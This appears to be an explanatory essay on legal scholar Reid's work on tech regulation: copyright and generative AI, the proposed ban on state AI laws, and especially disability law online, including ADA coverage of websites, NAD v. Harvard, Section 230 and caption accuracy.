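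Reid can fairly answer that the alternatives are political too. The Texas legislature was at least as partisan as the FCC. An agency usually has to publish a reasoned response to its critics and show a court that its decision was not arbitrary, while the legislature had to do neither. These duties make capture easier to expose and sudden reversals harder.

They do less to protect against a president who decides the outcome first and leaves the agency to find reasons for it. Reid's argument therefore depends on agencies having some independence as well as more power, and they have less independence now than when they built most of the record he admires. The case for agencies looks strongest on technical questions, such as how networks should connect, and weakest on which political speech a company must carry, where a president has the most to gain from interfering.

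### Copyright and generative AI

At the Silicon Flatirons Center's 2023 conference, Reid asked whether copyright was the right lens for AI policy. Reid (2025), in *What Copyright Can't Do*, comes much closer to answering this. People have tried to use copyright to protect privacy, help customers switch mobile networks and make works accessible to disabled people. Reid argues that copyright's structure often hinders such efforts, and uses the governance of generative AI as one of the case studies.

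Copyright mostly lets the owner of a work stop others from copying it or charge them for permission. Reid says it can do little to prevent harmful works, require useful ones, subsidise artists, stop owners and their licensees from using works harmfully, force owners to license their works, or help people use works in beneficial ways.

Suppose a company trains an image generator on an illustrator's drawings without asking. The illustrator can sue over the copying. The company will probably argue fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and a court will have to decide whether it applies. But several of the things people worry about do not depend on the answer:

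- The generator may take the illustrator's customers. If the company trains a new version only on pictures it has licensed, the illustrator may lose just as much work with no copyright claim at all. Copyright does not protect an artist's general style.
- A publisher may own the copyright in the drawings. It can then license them for training over the illustrator's objections and keep the money, unless their contract says otherwise.
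- Somebody may use the generator to make a sexual image of a neighbour. The neighbour usually has no copyright to enforce, since the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. Victims need a different law, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act.
- A university may want the same drawings to study bias in image generators. Fair use might excuse its copying, but would not oblige anyone to give it access to the files.

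*ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, concludes, as Reid does, that copyright is poorly suited to AI-generated content. It notes that copyright's original purpose was to encourage creativity.

The best argument on the other side is that copyright law can have serious financial consequences for AI developers. In August 2025, when Anthropic moved to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites, Reid posted that it was hard to know what to make of the news without the terms. The next month, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book. Few other American laws had cost an AI developer nearly as much.

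Yet the case fits Reid's argument rather well. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A developer could therefore comply by buying the books and scanning them. That would matter to the authors, who would be paid for one copy each, but it would not make the model any safer or more honest.

### The proposed ban on state AI laws

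In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. In posts that June, Reid predicted that the ban's vague terms would lead to long litigation.

One of those terms was "generally applicable law". The bill would have let states keep enforcing general laws against AI, as long as those laws treated AI the same as other systems that did a comparable job. For example, if a landlord's AI screening tool rejected applicants because of their race, the state could still have enforced its law against racial discrimination in housing, because that law applies to all landlords, however they choose tenants. But the ban would have covered a law that required audits only for AI screening tools.

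Suppose the state requires audits of every "tenant scoring system", including paper ones, but nearly all the landlords who use such systems use AI. The state would argue that its law was general, and the software company would argue that it was in effect an AI law. Judges would have to decide whether to go by the law's wording or its practical effect, and they might face the same question again in employment, insurance and medicine, which helps explain why Reid expected the lawsuits to last.

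The ban never became law because the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from the bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so to win, the task force still needed a federal statute or a constitutional argument.

Trump's order singled out Colorado, Reid's home state. Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that helped make important decisions about people, such as whether to give them a job, a home or a loan. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, which left another session to revise it. The 2025 ban would almost certainly have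 blocked much of the Act, because the Act imposed duties specific to AI.

Reid's doubts about state legislatures and his preference for federal agencies did not give him a clear reason to welcome the ban. He argued for agencies when writing about platforms and telecoms, so applying that argument to AI is an inference. Even if it does apply, the ban would have removed state rules without putting an expert federal regulator in their place. Reid's complaint about states also concerned laws controlling speech, and a law about biased hiring software raises fewer First Amendment problems. A state civil rights agency may also know more about hiring than the FCC does.

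Chatbots are closer to the cases Reid usually writes about because they produce language. In August 2025, Reid responded online to an argument that OpenAI had exposed itself to something like malpractice claims by offering teenagers an all-purpose chat service. Doctors and other professionals can be liable for advice that the First Amendment would protect if a friend gave it. Reid was unsure about the conclusion but thought the argument raised a critical question about the "baseline" for judging an open-ended chatbot. The company may owe a distressed teenager a great deal of care if a court compares the chatbot to a therapist, but may owe almost none if the court compares it to a library book.

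## Disability rights, accessibility and automated technology

The ADA became law in July 1990, about five months before the first website appeared. Title III applies to any "place of public accommodation", and lawyers have spent more than two decades arguing about whether a website counts as a place. In *Internet Architecture and Disability* (2020), Reid argues that this dispute matters but has drawn attention away from the rest of the internet, including apps, networks and devices. In *Two paths for digital disability law* (2022), a column in *Communications of the ACM*, Reid wrote for computer scientists about the legal pressures behind accessible technology.

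### Is a website a place?

When Reid wrote the 2020 article, federal courts had given three different answers:

- In the First, Second and Seventh Circuits, the appeals regions that include Massachusetts, New York and Illinois, a website could be a place in its own right. One court compared Blue Apron, which sells meal ingredients online, to a grocery store.
- In the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, which include California and Florida, Title III covered a website only if it had a close enough connection to a physical place. Domino's website qualified because Domino's has restaurants, but eBay's did not.
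- In the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, even that connection was not enough. A court there rejected a claim over Macy's website, although Macy's has shops.

Federal courts have reached opposite results about the same company. In 2012, a court in Massachusetts applied Title III to Netflix, while one in California held that it did not apply because Netflix was not a physical place. The Supreme Court refused to hear Domino's appeal in 2019 and, as *Reviving Negotiated Rulemaking for an Accessible Internet* notes, has declined to resolve the question.

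The Justice Department proposed website rules in 2010 and withdrew the proposal in 2017. It has since adopted rules for state and local governments. In *Centering Disability Rights in US Tech Policy 35 Years After ADA*, Maitreya Shah of the American Association of People with Disabilities told Aboulafia (2025) that these rules cover only websites and web applications, and that regulators had not even started discussing whether AI systems are accessible.

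Reid explains the split between the courts with law professor Orin Kerr's distinction between a user's view of the internet and an engineer's. Shopping online feels to a user like visiting a shop, while an engineer sees computers exchanging data. Judges who adopt the user's view tend to apply Title III, and those who adopt the engineer's view tend to look for a physical place.

Reid thinks disability advocates are right to argue from the user's point of view, because this approach wins cases and reflects what people lose when they cannot use a website. But users cannot see most of the companies whose decisions determine whether a website works for them.

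### Who has to fix it?

Suppose a blind customer uses a screen reader, software that reads pages aloud, to order a cake from a bakery's website. The order button has no label, so the screen reader cannot read out what it does. The fault is in a template from the commercial website builder that the bakery used. The customer will probably sue the bakery, which may not know how to fix the button.

As of 2020, Reid knew of no significant lawsuit or settlement aimed at a website builder, even though WordPress alone hosted more than a third of the ten million most popular websites. In 2018 the head of WordPress's accessibility team resigned over a new editing tool with so many problems that most testers refused to look at it again. Squarespace told customers it could not advise them on complying with accessibility laws.

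Reid borrows a rule of thumb from other internet law scholars: regulate a problem in the layer of the internet where it arises, or as close to it as possible. The website builder should then fix its template, while the bakery should write descriptions of its own photographs of cakes. Across the whole internet, the division looks roughly like this:

| Part of the internet | Who could act | Main obstacle |
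|---|---|---|
| Content, such as a photo or video | Whoever makes or posts it | Captions or descriptions may cost an ordinary user too much |
| Applications, such as website builders and social networks | The company that runs the application | Title III's focus on places, and Section 230 where users supply the content |
| Networks | Internet service providers | Title III generally does not apply, and the FCC's rules keep changing |
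| Devices | Manufacturers | The FCC's rules cover only some kinds of device |

Reid offers this as a framework, not a finished set of rules. It works well for templates and menus, which a platform controls, but is much harder to apply to content that ordinary people post.

A parent who posts a free video of a birthday party could reasonably argue that paying for captions would be an undue burden under Title III. Making the platform pay human captioners is not obviously better, because YouTube users were already uploading more than 400 hours of video a minute in 2015.

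One possible model is the telephone relay service, which Congress created in another part of the ADA. A human or automated assistant joins a call and turns speech into text or sign language, and telephone users share the cost through their phone companies. Reid likes this way of spreading the cost but is unsure it would work for platforms that don't charge their users.

In 2014 *Mother Jones* reported that Verizon's lobbyists were telling members of Congress that net neutrality rules would hurt disabled people, who, they claimed, needed "fast lanes" for accessible services. Three national disability organisations said Verizon had not consulted them. At the FCC, Reid represented a coalition of deaf organisations and researchers that argued accessible services could work well on an open network.

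The coalition was more worried about what internet providers might do without the rules. Providers had already blocked video calling services that many deaf people use to talk in sign language. Data caps were also a problem, because signing over video uses far more data than a voice call. The FCC repealed its 2015 net neutrality rules in 2017 despite the coalition's objections.

Accessibility law also has gaps in its coverage of devices. A voice-controlled speaker can be very useful to a blind person but useless to someone who cannot hear its answers or speak clearly enough for it to recognize. The Justice Department has taken the position that the ADA does not directly cover the manufacture of products. The FCC has accessibility rules for phones and video players, but it has granted exemptions for some e-readers, video games and car entertainment systems.

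### *NAD v. Harvard*

In 2015 the National Association of the Deaf (NAD) sued Harvard and MIT for putting audio and video on their websites without captions. It relied on the ADA and on the Rehabilitation Act, an older law that bars disability discrimination in federally funded programmes.

Harvard first cited a federal regulation under which businesses do not have to stock special goods such as captioned videotapes. A judge rejected that defence in 2016. According to the legal database Midpage (2019), Harvard then argued that Title III did not cover online services without a connection to a physical place, that the Rehabilitation Act did not cover other people's content on Harvard's sites, and that Section 230 protected Harvard from claims over that content.

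In 2019, Magistrate Judge Katherine Robertson ruled that NAD could sue over Harvard's own videos, because precedent in Massachusetts favours applying the ADA to websites. But she held that Section 230 blocked the claims over content provided by third parties. Although she called NAD's plea for access "compelling", she found that existing case law did not allow an exception for disability claims.

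The next step was to determine whose content each item was. A promotional film by Harvard's press office would presumably be Harvard's, a video uploaded by a student might be the student's, and a professor's recorded lecture could be either. Both cases eventually settled, so no appeals court decided whether Robertson had read Section 230 correctly.

More broadly, Reid (2024) argues in *Race, Disability, and Section 230* that the law can leave schools with weaker civil rights duties online than in person. Schools have always depended on students and teachers, and before the internet nobody would have thought that this excused them from disability law. If a visiting speaker gives a talk in a lecture hall, for instance, the university may have to provide an interpreter for a deaf student. But if the speaker's own video of the talk appears on the university's website, Section 230 may protect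 the university from a claim over missing captions.

Disability law supports one of Reid's strongest arguments for changing Section 230, because it already supplies the cause of action that many other proposed carveouts lack. Reid still asks for "nuance, caution, and sharp tailoring". Many platforms help users make their posts accessible, and a badly written amendment could discourage them from doing so. Reid also worries that politicians who want platforms to carry more disinformation and hate speech could take over a civil rights bill.

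Reid wants reformers to work on the ADA alongside Section 230. If Congress removed Section 230's protection for uncaptioned videos and changed nothing else, a deaf student in Massachusetts could sue over the visiting speaker's video. But a deaf viewer in Pennsylvania who sued a video site with no physical premises would probably still lose, because Title III would not apply.

Rozolis (2026), in *Unmoderated Discrimination*, also wants to update both laws together, and would amend Section 230 so that platforms no longer have a categorical defence when content they host makes the internet less accessible. Reid gave Rozolis feedback on the article, but that does not mean Reid supports the amendment. Reid's essay does not propose specific wording.

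Rozolis's approach would suit universities fairly well, since they usually know who is posting on their websites and have a manageable number of videos. It is riskier for a site like YouTube, which could still plead undue burden but would lose the early exit from litigation that Section 230 provides. The site might also find it cheaper to delete uncaptioned videos than to caption them, which would not help deaf viewers. An amendment limited to institutions that choose who can post would avoid much of this problem and be closer to the narrow reform that Reid asks for.

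### Copyright and captions

Copyright has been another obstacle, because turning speech into captions or a printed book into audio can mean copying or adapting someone else's work. When NAD sued Netflix in Massachusetts, Netflix argued that adding captions to other companies' films might expose it to copyright claims. Publishers and authors raised similar copyright objections to the Amazon Kindle's ability to read books aloud.

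Reid wrote in a 2013 *Slate* article, excerpted in *Reid on How the DMCA Makes Digital Media Inaccessible* (2013), that fair use and other exceptions arguably already allow people to make accessible versions. The ban on breaking digital locks can still hinder them. Since the article appeared, a federal appeals court has held that copying books to make them accessible to disabled readers is fair use, and the Copyright Office has taken a similarly generous view.

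These victories only remove an obstacle, since permission to caption a film does not oblige anybody to do it. In *Copyright And Disability*, Reid argues that copyright should never have had such a large role in disability policy, and that disability law has to determine how works actually become accessible. His later work on what copyright cannot do also discusses this limit.

### When a caption reverses the meaning

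Software could make captioning cheap enough that undue burden is no longer a good excuse for not providing captions. In the 2020 article, Reid suggested automation as a possible answer to the volume of content on platforms. Software could already caption videos and describe photographs for blind users, and researchers were working on automating audio descriptions of video and plain-language versions of websites for people with intellectual disabilities.

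Reid warned that many of these tools still had significant quality problems. In a footnote, Reid admitted to fitting computer scientist Ed Felten's observation that lawyers tend to look for technological solutions while technologists look for legal ones.

Captioning software might transcribe a pharmacist's warning, "You can't take these tablets with alcohol," with "can" instead of "can't". If that is the only error in a 1,500-word video, the captions are more than 99.9 percent accurate. Another program that misspelled 15 names would score only 99 percent, but its captions would be much safer. A hearing viewer might notice that the text contradicts what the pharmacist said, but a deaf viewer may have no reason to doubt it, particularly if the captions are usually good.

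A quality standard therefore has to cover the effects of errors as well as their number. The FCC's standards for television captions cover accuracy, timing, completeness and placement. Timing can matter as much as wording. If the warning about one medicine appears after the pharmacist has moved on to a second, viewers may think it applies to the second.

Reid notes that the main international guidelines for websites are much less detailed about captions than the FCC's rules. But the FCC's rules for online video apply only to programmes that have appeared on television with captions, so they would not cover the pharmacist. As counsel to TDI, Reid asked the FCC for guidance on speech recognition for live television, where there is little time to correct a caption before viewers see it.

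It is also unclear who would be responsible for the error in the pharmacist's caption. Reid leaves open whether a third party that produces poor captions could be liable under the ADA, and does not address in these works how Section 230 complicates the question. The pharmacist said "can't" but the platform's software wrote "can", so a court could treat the error as the platform's own content, following the reasoning in the case about Meta's AI-written adverts.

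On that reading, a platform that left the video uncaptioned would have Section 230's protection under the Harvard ruling, but one that tried to caption it might not. This is close to the penalty for moderating that Congress passed Section 230 to remove. A careful amendment could reduce the problem by protecting platforms that meet a caption standard and correct errors promptly.

### The curb-cut effect

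Companies often justify accessibility by saying that it helps everyone. The usual example is the curb cut, a small ramp from the pavement to the road that helps people with prams or suitcases as well as wheelchair users. Captions also help hearing people in noisy bars. Reid, who examined this idea in *The Curb-Cut Effect and the Perils of Accessibility without Disability* (2024), told Aboulafia that it drives much of the industry's approach, "for better and for worse". Reid accepts that the wider benefits can be real, but thinks features that offer them address only some of the problems disabled people have with technology.

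Broadcasters opposed television captions that everybody would see because they thought hearing viewers would find them distracting. Engineers therefore had to hide the captions in an unused part of the television signal, where deaf viewers could switch them on. If the case for captions had depended on what hearing viewers wanted, deaf viewers might have waited much longer.

Treating accessibility as a way to improve a product for everyone can lower standards. Someone watching the pharmacist's video in a bar may be happy with captions that convey the general idea, but a deaf patient needs captions that include the word "can't". Some tools, such as relay calls in sign language, may never have many users without disabilities, so a company that thinks this way has little reason to pay for them. A civil rights duty does not depend on how many other customers benefit.

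For Reid, the most important question is how much political power disabled people have over decisions about technology. In the conversation with Aboulafia, Reid applied this to AI, saying that disabled people should have a say in decisions including how services are designed and how language models are trained.

### Exclusion that is hard to see

Reid also told Aboulafia that AI is difficult to campaign against, and used the history of film to explain why. Deaf people could follow silent films and act in them. When sound arrived, deaf actors lost their work and deaf audiences lost a popular form of entertainment. This obvious harm gave people a clear reason to campaign for captions. But once captions had solved part of the problem, it became harder to keep up pressure over the rest, such as the lost jobs.

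Reid said that with AI, much of the exclusion is hard to find and to explain to others. Shah gave an example from a lawsuit against Workday, whose hiring software many employers use. The plaintiff had applied for about 100 jobs through the platform and received only rejections, some in the middle of the night, when it seemed unlikely that a person had read the application.

Cynthia Bennett, a researcher at Google, pointed out that a web developer can check a fixed page for accessibility before publishing it but cannot predict everything a generative AI system will produce. She therefore wants new guidance for content that changes with each request.

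A deaf viewer notices missing captions immediately, but a rejected job applicant usually cannot see how hiring software scored the application or whether applicants without disabilities did better. To bring a discrimination claim, the applicant may first need records that only the employer or the software company has.
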